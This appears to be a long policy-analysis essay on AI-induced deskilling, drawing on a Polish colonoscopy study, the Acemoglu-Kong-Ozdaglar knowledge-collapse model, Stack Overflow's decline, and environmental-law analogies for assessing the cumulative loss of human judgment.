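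Professional standards offer a possible threshold. International guidelines recommend a minimum detection rate of 25%, according to Orzeszko and colleagues, and Centrum.cz treats the Polish result as a fall below the European minimum. Ahmed, Le Breton and Berzin (2026) report that recent guidelines raised the performance goal from 25% to 35%, with different thresholds by sex. The Polish doctors' overall rate fell below 25% after the AI arrived, but it was below 35% from the start. Two of the four centres were below 25% before they had AI, so a low rate alone is not a sign of deskilling.

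It is also doubtful that either figure suits these patients. Ahmed and colleagues discuss the goal for screening, whereas the Polish study covered diagnostic colonoscopies, and almost half of the patients were under 60. Pedersen and colleagues note that screening produces much higher detection rates than other examinations. Rates also depend on the population. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, recorded rates above 50% in US veterans' hospitals even before AI, but this does not mean that those doctors were twice as skilled as the Polish ones. An assessor would need a minimum adjusted for age, sex and the reason for the examination, so 25% is only an assumption for this trial.

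The next step is to list everything else that affects the same skill. The table shows how much of the assessment could be completed with the available evidence.

| Part of the assessment | What an assessor could enter | Filled by |
|---|---|---|
| Valued component | Ability to find adenomas without AI | Assumption that it is worth protecting |
| Boundary | All endoscopists in Poland | Assumption |
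| Indicator | Unaided adenoma detection rate | Data on 19 doctors |
| Baseline | 28.4% in autumn 2021 | Data for four centres; assumption for the country |
| Threshold | 25% | Assumption |
| Effect of regular AI use | A fall of 6.0 points | Data, with disputed cause |
| AI in other Polish hospitals | Number of hospitals and share of examinations | Not filled |
| Changes in training | Better unaided detection after training with AI | Data on six doctors; nothing national |
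| Changes in workload | Nearly twice as many examinations | Data for four centres; effect on skill not filled |
| Retirement of doctors trained before AI | Number leaving each year | Not filled |
| Recovery after AI is removed | No lasting loss | Data from Norway; assumption for Poland |

The biggest gap is the number of hospitals using AI, which studies of detection rates can't provide. An assessor could still calculate scenarios by assuming that the four centres are typical of Poland, that hospitals are equal in size, and that the unaided rate falls by the same amount at every hospital adopting AI. If that fall is six points, as at the four centres, the national unaided rate would drop below 25% once about 57% of hospitals had adopted AI. If it is 10.5 points, the top of the confidence interval, 32% would be enough. If it is 1.6 points, the rate would still be 26.8% with AI in every hospital.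 Better data on the size of the effect would therefore be at least as useful as an exact count of hospitals using AI.

These scenarios add up separate losses, but it isn't obvious that the losses interact. A sixth dam further harms salmon that have already passed five, but AI in Kraków doesn't directly affect a doctor's skill in Gdańsk. The hospitals are connected mainly through the reserve of skilled doctors. A hospital whose software fails can borrow doctors or send patients elsewhere, but this stops working when most other hospitals depend on the same software. The hospitals also share a supply of newly trained doctors. Only a national assessment would show how many skilled doctors remained.

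A national average could still hide a loss by staying above 25% while many doctors fell far below. Counting the doctors who meet the minimum would be better, but that takes many examinations. In the Polish study, each doctor did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies after the AI arrived. With so few, a doctor whose true rate was 25% could easily score between about 10% and 40%. A hospital would need nearly 300 unaided examinations to estimate one doctor's rate to within five percentage points. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the system off. These sessions would protect the skill and supply the missing data, but patients examined in them might lose whatever benefit the AI offers.

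### Setting the gains against the loss

That benefit is fairly well established, at least for finding more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Studies of everyday practice have often found less, but Dominitz and colleagues found a clear gain after US veterans' hospitals received the software in a random order. The rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it. Because the baseline rates were measured before the AI arrived, a loss of unaided skill can't have inflated the gain. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on deskilling remains undetermined.

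Whether a health service finds more adenomas overall depends on how often its doctors use AI. Suppose AI adds 8.1 points when it is on and doctors lose 6 points when it is off. The service would then find more adenomas if doctors used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But if Budzyń and colleagues are right about the trials, the 8.1 points may be a gain over doctors who had already lost skill. If those doctors had lost the full 6 points, AI would add only 2.1 points to their original rate, and the service would need to use it in about 74% of examinations to match that rate. In the Polish data, no amount of AI use would be enough, because even the aided rate was below the original one.

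This sum treats every adenoma as equally important, which is a weakness. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already had high detection rates, the extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and doctors found about as many advanced ones with AI as without. Henry and East make a broader objection in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). They argue that the detection rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that points out tiny growths could raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough, which would make the rate a less useful indicator.

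Henry and East support this with figures from the Japanese study, in which doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. They think the two groups probably differed in some unrecorded way. This is plausible, but it also means the matching did not make the groups fully comparable, which weakens the study's evidence against deskilling.

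Cancer rates would be more informative than detection rates. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports on a large analysis of US health records, in which cancers appearing between examinations were nearly half as common with AI as under earlier practice. Other improvements over the same years could explain some of that difference. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, found that no randomised trial had yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancers or deaths. The effect of lost skill on cancer rates is also uncertain, since a doctor who misses only tiny adenomas may do little harm. A health service would therefore be weighing a probable gain in detection against a possible loss of skill, without knowing how either affects the number of people who get cancer.

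### Judgment without a correct answer

Colonoscopy is an easy case despite these difficulties. A laboratory can examine what the doctor removed and confirm whether it was an adenoma. It can't reveal what the doctor missed, but similar groups of patients should have similar numbers of adenomas, so a falling detection rate is a warning sign.

Experiments on skill also usually need tasks with correct answers. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* describes a study that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026, in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. According to the site's other article, the study had 52 programmers, and those who accepted code from the AI scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without it. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations did better. The programmers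 were learning a new skill, whereas the Polish doctors had practised theirs for decades, but in both studies the researchers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Benefits decisions often lack such a check. Suppose caseworkers approved 28% of disability claims before AI was introduced, and afterwards approved 22% of the claims they decided without it. They might have become worse at recognising disability or better at applying the rules, and the figures alone can't show which. An assessor could use old files to test caseworkers on the parts of a claim that have a correct answer, such as whether the applicant's income is below the limit. But competent caseworkers often disagree about whether someone is too ill to work.

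Appeals are a limited guide to how well caseworkers judge claims. Claimants rarely appeal against an approval, so appeals provide little information about claims that were wrongly approved. Many people with a good case never appeal. A tribunal may also reverse a refusal because it has seen new medical evidence, even though the caseworker may have judged the original file well.

Sentencing is even harder to assess. If a judge releases an offender who commits another crime, that is some evidence of how well the judge predicted the risk, though even good predictions are sometimes wrong. If the judge sends the offender to prison, nobody learns what the offender would have done if released. A sentence also has to fit the seriousness of the crime, and no later event can show whether it did.

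An assessor could test parts of these skills by planting errors. For example, a test file might contain an AI system's recommendation based on another person's medical report. The assessor could count how many caseworkers noticed, and repeat the test every year with similar files. This would measure how well people check a decision, but it would be a weaker test of whether they could make a difficult one themselves.

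Two caseworkers could decide the same file separately, without seeing the system's answer. Frequent disagreement might mean that they no longer shared a clear understanding of the rules. But, as with the Canadian immigration department's checks on its tools, close agreement would not prove them competent, because both might have picked up the same habits from the system.

A court could also compare written reasons from before and after it introduced AI. It would keep a sample of the older judgments and later mix them with new ones that judges wrote without AI. It would then remove the dates and ask a panel of experienced judges which ones dealt properly with the evidence and arguments. The panel would be giving opinions, so the court would need several members and a record of how often they disagreed. Colonoscopy has a minimum detection rate partly because researchers could compare doctors'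 rates with their patients' later cancers. The court would have no similar way to work out how good a judge's reasons must be, so the profession would have to choose a standard and defend it. That standard could also drift, because eventually nobody on the panel would have learned to sentence before AI.

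## A model of how AI use could erode shared knowledge

The Polish study was too small and too short to show what could happen to a whole profession's knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study that question in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, using a mathematical model of a community in which AI gives people good advice about their own situations while their shared knowledge slowly disappears.

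### How one person's learning helps other people

The model covers decisions that need two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* is the same for everyone, such as how a disease develops or what a bond is. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms or how much risk an investor can bear. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who has noted all of a patient's symptoms still can't treat the disease if she doesn't understand it.

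People often acquire both kinds of knowledge at once. A software engineer who tracks down a rare fault can repair her own system and also post the solution on a public forum, where it mostly benefits other people. Economists call an effect on others an externality when the decision-maker ignores it. If an AI system gives her the repair, she has no reason to work it out herself, and she never posts the solution. Like Kahn's railway passengers, the engineers make individually sensible choices that together produce a result none of them chose.

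### The equations

In each period of the model, every member of a new generation makes one decision. General knowledge is an estimate of something that keeps changing, and X, the shared stock of that knowledge, is the precision of the estimate. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, a standard measure of how far off an estimate tends to be. Y is the precision of a person's estimate of their own situation. These letters are simpler than the paper's.

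The function G turns precision into the probability that an estimate is close enough to use. It is 0% at a precision of 0, 68% at 1 and 95% at 4. In the simplest version of the model, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are close enough, so a person can expect

U = G(X) · G(Y) − e^α / α

Here e is the effort they put into learning. The last term is the cost of that effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply the cost rises. Their knowledge of their own situation comes from three sources:

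Y = s + b·e + τ

The first, s, is what they know at the start. The second is effort, where b is the precision that each unit adds. The third, τ, is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Effort and advice are parts of the same sum, so one can replace the other. A person keeps learning until a little more effort would cost as much as it gained:

e^(α−1) = b · G(X) · g(Y)

The term g(Y) is how much G rises when precision increases slightly. It shrinks as Y grows, so accurate advice reduces the reward for learning. A larger shared stock raises that reward, because G(X) multiplies it. The person's own contribution to the stock doesn't appear, because it is too small to affect their decision.

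Everyone's effort together determines X′, the stock that the next generation inherits:

1/X′ = 1/(X + c·I·e) + D

I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and c is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces. D is how much the world changes between periods, for example because new diseases appear. If nobody learned anything, these changes would make the old knowledge less accurate every period.

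### When the stock collapses

One condition for collapse is that people cut their effort sharply when the reward for learning falls. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when that reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value of this elasticity is 4.

If the stock is already close to zero and then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual effort only halves, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 8, their effort falls to about a sixteenth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

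When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of shared knowledge, but the stock always settles above zero. When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, the outcome depends on the starting stock. A community that starts above a tipping point reaches a high level of knowledge, while one that starts below it drifts towards zero. If the AI's accuracy is above that threshold, the stock dwindles towards zero wherever it starts.

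The table gives illustrative numbers for an invented community with an elasticity of 8. They come from the equations above with s = 1, b = 1, D = 0.25 and c·I = 31.8 million.

| Period | Stock with AI accuracy 0.5, starting at 1.00 | Stock with AI accuracy 0.5, starting at 0.50 | Stock with AI accuracy 1.0, starting at 2.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
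| 10 | 2.26 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 2.38 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

With an AI accuracy of 0.5, the tipping point is a knowledge stock of about 0.64. If a community starts with a stock of 1.00, the first generation's learning adds 0.47. Change in the world then reduces the total from 1.47 to 1.08, so the next generation starts with more. If a community starts with 0.50, people see less point in learning and add only 0.05. Change in the world then reduces the total from 0.55 to 0.49, and the decline continues. Without AI, the tipping point would be only about 0.07, and both communities would have recovered.

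The third community starts at the high level that the first one reached, but its AI is twice as accurate. In this example, a community can't sustain the high level once accuracy passes about 0.56. The more accurate AI helps at first. People judge their own situation correctly 84% of the time instead of 78%, so 74% of the first generation's decisions succeed instead of 68%. By period 20, only 28% succeed, because people no longer have the general knowledge to use the advice, even though it is as good as before.

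### Why more accurate AI can make people worse off

More accurate AI advice helps people directly, but this benefit shrinks as accuracy rises, since someone who is already right most of the time has little left to gain. It also harms later generations indirectly, because people learn less and leave behind a smaller stock of shared knowledge. This harm grows as the stock shrinks, because each further loss matters more. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild technical assumption, long-run welfare rises with accuracy up to some point (which may be zero) and falls after it.

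In the invented community, 65% of decisions succeed in the long run without AI. With AI, the success rate peaks at 70% when the AI's accuracy is about 0.37, then falls to 68% at 0.5 and nearly 60% just below 0.56. Above 0.56, it eventually drops to zero. An official who looked only at long-run success rates would see a modest decline and might not realise how close the community was to collapse.

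Better pooling of human knowledge has no such drawback. If more people share what they learn, the same effort produces a larger stock of shared knowledge, which gives everyone more reason to learn. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. But pooling has diminishing returns. In the invented community, having ten times as many people share their knowledge would raise the collapse threshold only from 0.56 to 0.93, still below the accuracy of the third community's AI.

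### A halt, then a permanent cap

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-phase policy for a community at risk of collapse. A regulator first blocks the AI's advice, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock of shared knowledge grows back above the tipping point. The regulator then lets the AI return but permanently limits its accuracy to the level that maximises long-run welfare, adding random noise to the advice if necessary.

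The third community might need both phases. Capping the AI's accuracy at 0.37 in period 20 would come too late on its own, because the community's stock is 0.19 by then, below the tipping point of about 0.33 for that accuracy. If the community only halted AI use, the decline would resume when the AI returned at full accuracy. But three periods without AI would raise the stock to 0.77, and it would then climb to about 3.2 under the cap.

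The regulator can skip the halt if the stock of shared knowledge is high enough, and can skip the cap if the AI's accuracy is no higher than the best level. The Stone Center's summary omits these exceptions and says the two-phase policy is necessary "in general." A halt can fail if the stock has fallen so low that people would not rebuild it even without AI.

Fishery managers do something similar when they close a depleted fishery and later reopen it with a catch limit. But fish breed by themselves during the closure, whereas knowledge recovers only if people start learning again. A catch limit also restricts the catch directly, while the proposed cap would make advice worse in the hope that people would study more. A regulator would have to explain to patients why their doctor's software was deliberately less accurate than it could be. The regulator would also have no measured limit to work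 from, unlike the Dutch nitrogen regulators.

The proof that the policy is best also leaves out the welfare lost during the halt. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, in which any temporary loss counts for nothing, even if three generations are worse off without AI.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the cap politically infeasible because no company wants to degrade its own product and a country that imposed one alone would fall behind its competitors. They think limits within a single profession or mandatory warnings are more realistic, and they prefer to strengthen the institutions that pool human knowledge. Strengthening these institutions is more practical, since a professional body can maintain a public archive of difficult cases without waiting for an international agreement.

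### People who keep learning anyway

In the model, everyone in a generation is identical and cuts back together. The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older, experienced people whose main work is passing on what they know. She compares them to grandmothers, whose role, in some theories of human evolution, explains why people live long past childbearing age. These experienced people don't teach to solve their own problems, so AI doesn't remove their reason for teaching. If they add even a little to the stock of shared knowledge every period, it can't fall to zero.

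Robbins is right about the mathematics, and it changes the outcome for the invented community. Suppose experienced people add 0.1 to the stock each period, about 3% of what everyone's learning adds at the high level of 2.38. With an AI accuracy of 0.5, this contribution removes the trap, so even the community that started at 0.50 would recover. It helps less at an accuracy of 1.0, where the stock settles at about 0.6 and people have a 56% chance of getting the general part of a decision right, compared with 88% at the high level.

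Her argument is weaker on where these people come from. She treats them as a demographic fact, but age alone doesn't make someone an experienced doctor. If young doctors stop learning, there will be fewer experts to teach the generation after them. Experienced people may lose skill too, if AI did cause the decline among the veteran Polish doctors.

### Whether AI can add to the stock

Kallel and El Louadi's strongest objection to the model is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures and whose results any biologist can use. AI might also help people share more knowledge, such as by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

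Only the basic version of the model sets AI's contribution to zero, though Kallel and El Louadi describe the model as a whole this way. Acemoglu and colleagues also study a version in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. The stock of knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still falls as the AI's advice becomes more accurate. In another version, AI improves the pooling of knowledge, and Acemoglu and colleagues' conclusions hold only if this improvement is not too fast. Kallel and El Louadi's point still matters because AI's own contribution might not stay fixed but grow as AI improves. If it grew fast enough, the stock could rise even while people learned less.

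Kallel and El Louadi also argue that two fixed categories of knowledge leave no room for new abilities, such as skill at working with AI. That may be so, but nobody has shown that such abilities would replace what people lose. They also argue that people have feared for human thought since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and that those fears mostly proved exaggerated. This argument is weaker because they accept that AI, unlike writing, can replace reasoning itself.

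They expect AI's advice to get worse in fields where the shared stock has shrunk, because their simplified account assumes that AI depends on the same stock as people do. They treat this as the model's most distinctive prediction and propose testing it, but that would not test the original model, because τ in its equations stays the same however little general knowledge remains.

### Evidence from Stack Overflow

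The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates that activity there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected.

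The decline has since become much steeper. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that the monthly count fell to that number from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014. Annual totals, which exclude deleted questions, show when the decline accelerated.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

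The number of questions on the site was already falling by about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022, and users had long complained that its moderators were hostile. From 2022 to 2025 it fell by an average of 57% a year. The timing strongly suggests that AI contributed to the fall, but it doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, question the 25% estimate because a comparison with other websites can't separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They compared 26 advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. When they repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found false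 "effects" as large as the published ones.

This is a good reason to distrust any precise early figure, including the 25%. It is a weaker reason to doubt the later collapse of Stack Overflow, which is far larger than the drift they found. Their main comparison also ends in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The Reddit results do show that people still ask each other for help in some places, so an assessor should not treat one programming site as a measure of shared knowledge in general.

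The questions that disappeared may also have been the least valuable, since the community loses very little when a beginner doesn't ask a question the site has already answered many times. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li in which questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month.

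But Han and colleagues report shares of a total that was falling sharply. If their Python shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025, a drop of almost 90%. Sharma and Li's data end in 2023, before most of the decline. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) gives Robbins some support by citing research showing that newer users account for most of the decline while experienced contributors remain active, but fewer newcomers could still mean fewer experts later.

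Kallel and El Louadi add that programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats or company wikis, so the knowledge may have moved rather than disappeared. In this model, the move is still a partial loss. A solution in a company wiki helps that company's staff but not the millions who could have found it on a public site, which makes I smaller in the equations. A solution in a private chat reaches nobody else unless the AI company uses it to improve its models.

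The number of new questions also measures what people add to the stock, not the stock itself. Stack Overflow still has roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers that anyone can read. These posts will become less useful as programming tools change (the effect D represents), but nobody has measured how fast.

### Shared knowledge and human judgment

The stock in this model is knowledge, not judgment. People in the model always make the best possible use of the information they have, and they have no skills that fade without practice. If the AI disappeared, they would immediately start learning as much as the shared stock made worthwhile. A doctor who has lost the habit of searching a bowel carefully can't recover it at once, so a halt to AI use might take much longer to work in a real profession than in the model. An assessor using this model would also miss the loss of judgment in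 a profession that had excellent textbooks but very few members who could decide a hard case without AI.

No one has measured the model's threshold in a real population. Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical and don't estimate the elasticity of effort or any other quantity in it. Kallel and El Louadi therefore reject the claim, popular on social media, that the paper proves AI will destroy human knowledge. They expect the elasticity to vary between occupations, because licences, legal liability and professional pride keep doctors and lawyers learning even when AI could provide the answers.

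Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying employers that introduce AI to some teams before others. Researchers would compare how much each team contributed to public knowledge before and after, and record separately whether people contributed less or stopped altogether. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this would measure only the short-run response that outsiders can see. Whether the stock of public knowledge collapses depends on how people respond over decades, as training and professional habits change.

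## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Nobody has measured the threshold for shared knowledge, and a cumulative assessment of AI delegation would start with several other gaps that environmental law has at least partly filled.

| | NEPA under the 1978 rules | Dutch nitrogen rules | *Yahey* | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valued component | Any resource, ecosystem or community the agency selects | Each protected habitat | A way of life built on hunting, fishing and trapping | People's ability to make and check a class of decisions without AI |
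| Indicator | The agency's choice in each review | Nitrogen deposition | Disturbed land, moose numbers and members' testimony | Unaided performance, for the few skills that anyone measures |
| Baseline | Past condition of the resource, or a future without the project | Condition of the site at designation | The treaty promise and older hunting patterns | Performance before AI, which few organisations recorded |
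| Threshold | A "significant" effect | Critical deposition value | Rights "significantly or meaningfully diminished" | None |
| Who must assess | The agency deciding on the project | The developer and the permitting authority | A court, after the community sued | Nobody for the total; some public bodies for single systems |
| Consequence of passing the limit | Disclosure, after which the agency may still approve | No permit, with a narrow exception | No more approvals that infringe the treaty without justification | None |

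The first four rows are easier to complete than the rest. Laws already protect things that, like human abilities, are hard to define. Nelson (2025), in *Conceptualization*, gives examples of laws that protect landscapes, environmental justice and a cultural right to hunt, but warns that such things are harder to define and set thresholds for than a single pollutant. Lawmakers can leave some of that work to others. California's groundwater law lists six kinds of undesirable result, such as a chronic fall in water levels, and local agencies must put numbers on them. A law on human judgment could similarly list the decisions that matter and leave each profession to set its own minimum.

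Canadian guidance on Indigenous rights is an even closer match. Under this guidance, assessors should evaluate "whether the present ability of the community to exercise rights has been diminished" by cumulative effects or other causes. An assessor could ask the same question about people's ability to decide benefit claims as about a community's ability to hunt.

The delay between cause and harm is similar too. Nelson points out that a well can lower groundwater far away decades after pumping starts, so the present state of an aquifer doesn't show what existing permits will do to it. A hospital that automates its trainees' routine work today still has its experienced doctors, and may not notice a problem until they retire.

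Some Canadian developers have claimed that their project does no significant harm because the area is already in poor condition. Assessors should also expect this argument, which an office with only a few competent caseworkers left could make about its next AI system.

### Delegation without a permit

A NEPA review starts when a federal agency has a decision to make. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) puts the number of federal actions subject to the Act at over 100,000 a year, including permits and licences. Most delegation of judgment to AI needs no permit, so nothing triggers a review when a manager or a doctor starts using a system.

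*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two young staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2025. They pasted descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an inclusive experience. DOGE based its decision to end more than 1,400 grants on the answers, and in May 2026 a federal court ruled the cuts unconstitutional. This took only a chatbot and a one-line question, so a review tied to permits or purchases could easily have missed it.

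Governments can at least create a trigger for assessing the systems they buy. The consultancy Deloitte used generative AI in a health report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, and the report contained fake citations. According to iAfrica, the Canadian government has since changed its contract documents to require bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". The government may also assess the risks before or after awarding a contract. Officials could use the same step to record how many decisions a system would take over and how many staff would still make them. But procurement rules don't cover private employers or officials who use free chatbots.

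Pollution law has a more general answer, because it can start an assessment from a river's condition without anyone applying for a permit. The Clean Water Act generally requires no permit for the fertiliser that rain washes off thousands of American farms. But if a river fails its quality standard, the state must calculate how much of the pollutant the river can take each day and divide that total among the sources, including farm run-off. A health ministry could likewise test a sample of doctors every year and begin an assessment when the results fell. This fits Nelson's view that crossing a threshold calls for action, whether the cause was one project, a thousand projects or a cyclone.

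This approach is weak on enforcement. States rely largely on subsidies and voluntary measures to reduce farm run-off, so officials may know exactly how overloaded a river is and still be unable to make farmers change their practices. A ministry that found doctors were losing skills might have the same trouble with private hospitals.

### Power over one system at a time

Whoever approves an AI system for one office usually has no authority over the systems in other offices. In the United States, *Seven County* has made it easier for agencies to ignore projects outside their control.

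But an official can take account of existing systems without having power over them. Nelson describes New Jersey's environmental justice rules of 2023, which apply to certain kinds of facility in "overburdened communities". The state defines these communities by income, minority status and English proficiency, and publishes a map of them. A company that wants to build there must show that its facility won't add enough to the existing burden to make it disproportionate. The official handling the application can't close the older plants nearby, but can consider their pollution when deciding whether to allow another.

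A state could publish the number of its competent caseworkers in the same way and require every programme to use that figure. The programme proposing the sixteenth system in the caseworker example would then have had to report that caseworkers had only 12.5 cases a year to spare above the minimum. As with Dutch nitrogen permits, this would put the burden on latecomers.

Professional regulators have another kind of authority, because they license people regardless of employer. A medical board could require all its doctors to do some examinations without AI each year, which no single hospital could arrange for the whole country. This wouldn't work for programmers or benefits caseworkers, who usually have no licensing body.

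### Three Mile Island and the physical environment

Even if Congress restored the duty to study cumulative effects under NEPA, the Act would not cover the loss of human judgment, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983). The case concerned the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where an accident in March 1979 damaged one of two reactors. The operator had already shut down the other for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to stay shut until the Commission could determine whether it was safe. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of local residents, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm and damage the well-being of nearby communities. The Commission declined to consider these harms. An appeals court ruled that it had to, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

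Nobody in the case disputed that NEPA can cover psychological health, but the Court held that an effect counts only if it has a reasonably close causal relationship to a change in the physical environment. Restarting the reactor would release warm water and low-level radiation, and the Commission had studied both. The residents' distress, however, would come from perceiving a risk, which by definition hasn't physically happened.

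Justice Rehnquist's opinion gives an example that closely resembles AI delegation. Suppose the federal health department made its rules so strict that many adequate hospitals closed, and people who couldn't afford the remaining ones became seriously ill. NEPA would not require the department to study that harm, even if many people died, because it would not follow from a change in the physical environment. The same reasoning excludes caseworkers' loss of skill when software decides their cases.

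A challenger who raised the loss of judgment in the review of a data centre would be unlikely to succeed, even though a data centre does change the physical environment. The causal chain would be much longer than the one the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, because it would run from the building to an AI system, then to the choices of thousands of employers, and finally to people's skills.

But the ruling interprets only one statute, and the justices left room for Congress to provide "a more explicit statutory instruction". Canada's Impact Assessment Act is already broader. For the projects it covers, assessors must consider changes to the environment and to "health, social or economic conditions", including cumulative effects. A new American statute could go further and explicitly include people's ability to make and check particular decisions.

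Its drafters would still have to address the Court's practical concern that agencies would have to spend scarce resources on psychiatric expertise unrelated to their assigned work, leaving less for protecting nature. This was a fair concern about a nuclear regulator that would have had to assess anxiety. It is much less of a problem for a health ministry assessing doctors, since the ministry needs to know about their competence anyway.

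### Slow reviews and fast models

An assessment of an AI system may be out of date before anyone finishes it. Federal impact statements take an average of 4.5 years, according to webinar slides from NAEP (2024), the US association of environmental professionals. Congress set a general limit of two years in 2023. The leading AI companies release new models every few months. A company that released one every three months would release eight in two years and 18 in 4.5 years.

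Agencies can work faster, but the quality may suffer. *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month* (Northey and Stevenson, 2025) reported that the Interior Department aimed to finish reviews of some projects, such as mines and oil wells, within 28 days while the administration was firing federal staff. Wind and solar projects did not qualify. NEPA experts warned in *Interior wants to do NEPA reviews in 28 days* (Stevenson, 2025) that the resulting studies might take little account of conditions on the ground.

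The comparison with model releases does less damage to the analogy if the assessor studies people instead of models. A new model matters to such an assessment only if it changes how many decisions people hand over or how they practise. An annual test of unaided caseworkers would remain useful whichever model their office had bought. But it might come too late for some skills. If AI caused the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, it did so within a few months.

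Nebraska's water law shows how officials could act before they have all the evidence. Nelson explains that a state agency may make a preliminary finding that an area's water is fully appropriated, which roughly means that existing users already have rights to all of it. Default rules then apply while the agency investigates. Even if it reverses the finding, special rules stay in place for at least four years.

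If caseworkers' test results fell for one kind of decision, a ministry could similarly pause further automation of those decisions until it knew why. The pause might prove unnecessary, and claimants would have waited longer for their money. But an unnecessary pause in one kind of decision is a fairly small burden compared with retraining a whole workforce.

### What an inventory leaves out

An assessor would also need to know who has delegated which decisions. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but the number of items in an inventory can give little idea of how much judgment staff have handed over. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found 82 items in the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inventory, some of which are not public. The count appears to include pilots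 and retired tools, and many of the tools in use do ordinary office work such as scheduling meetings or comparing documents. EPA classed only one tool already in use as high-impact.

In April 2026 EPA announced a study that would be more helpful than a list of tools. Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Evidence Plan Seeks to Review Use of AI in Permitting* (2026) reports that the agency will compare which parts of its electronic permitting and water-pollution permit systems it has already automated. This would show which tasks staff no longer do.

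EPA has been less open about its impact assessments. *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), reports that the agency refused to release the assessments for its high-impact AI tools. PEER and another group have appealed. Canadian departments have to publish the equivalent documents, so an outsider can learn more about a Canadian work-permit tool than about EPA's high-impact AI tools.

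Even a complete federal inventory would leave out private use of AI. Most American doctors and lawyers work outside the federal government, and their employers have no duty to appear in the inventory. Nelson (2025), in *Information*, argues that laws on cumulative harm should be "information-making, not just information-taking", because companies may not want to share their data and governments may not want to publish theirs. Volunteers can sometimes help, and in her examples they record what regulators don't track, such as the many small dams that together reduce a river's flow.

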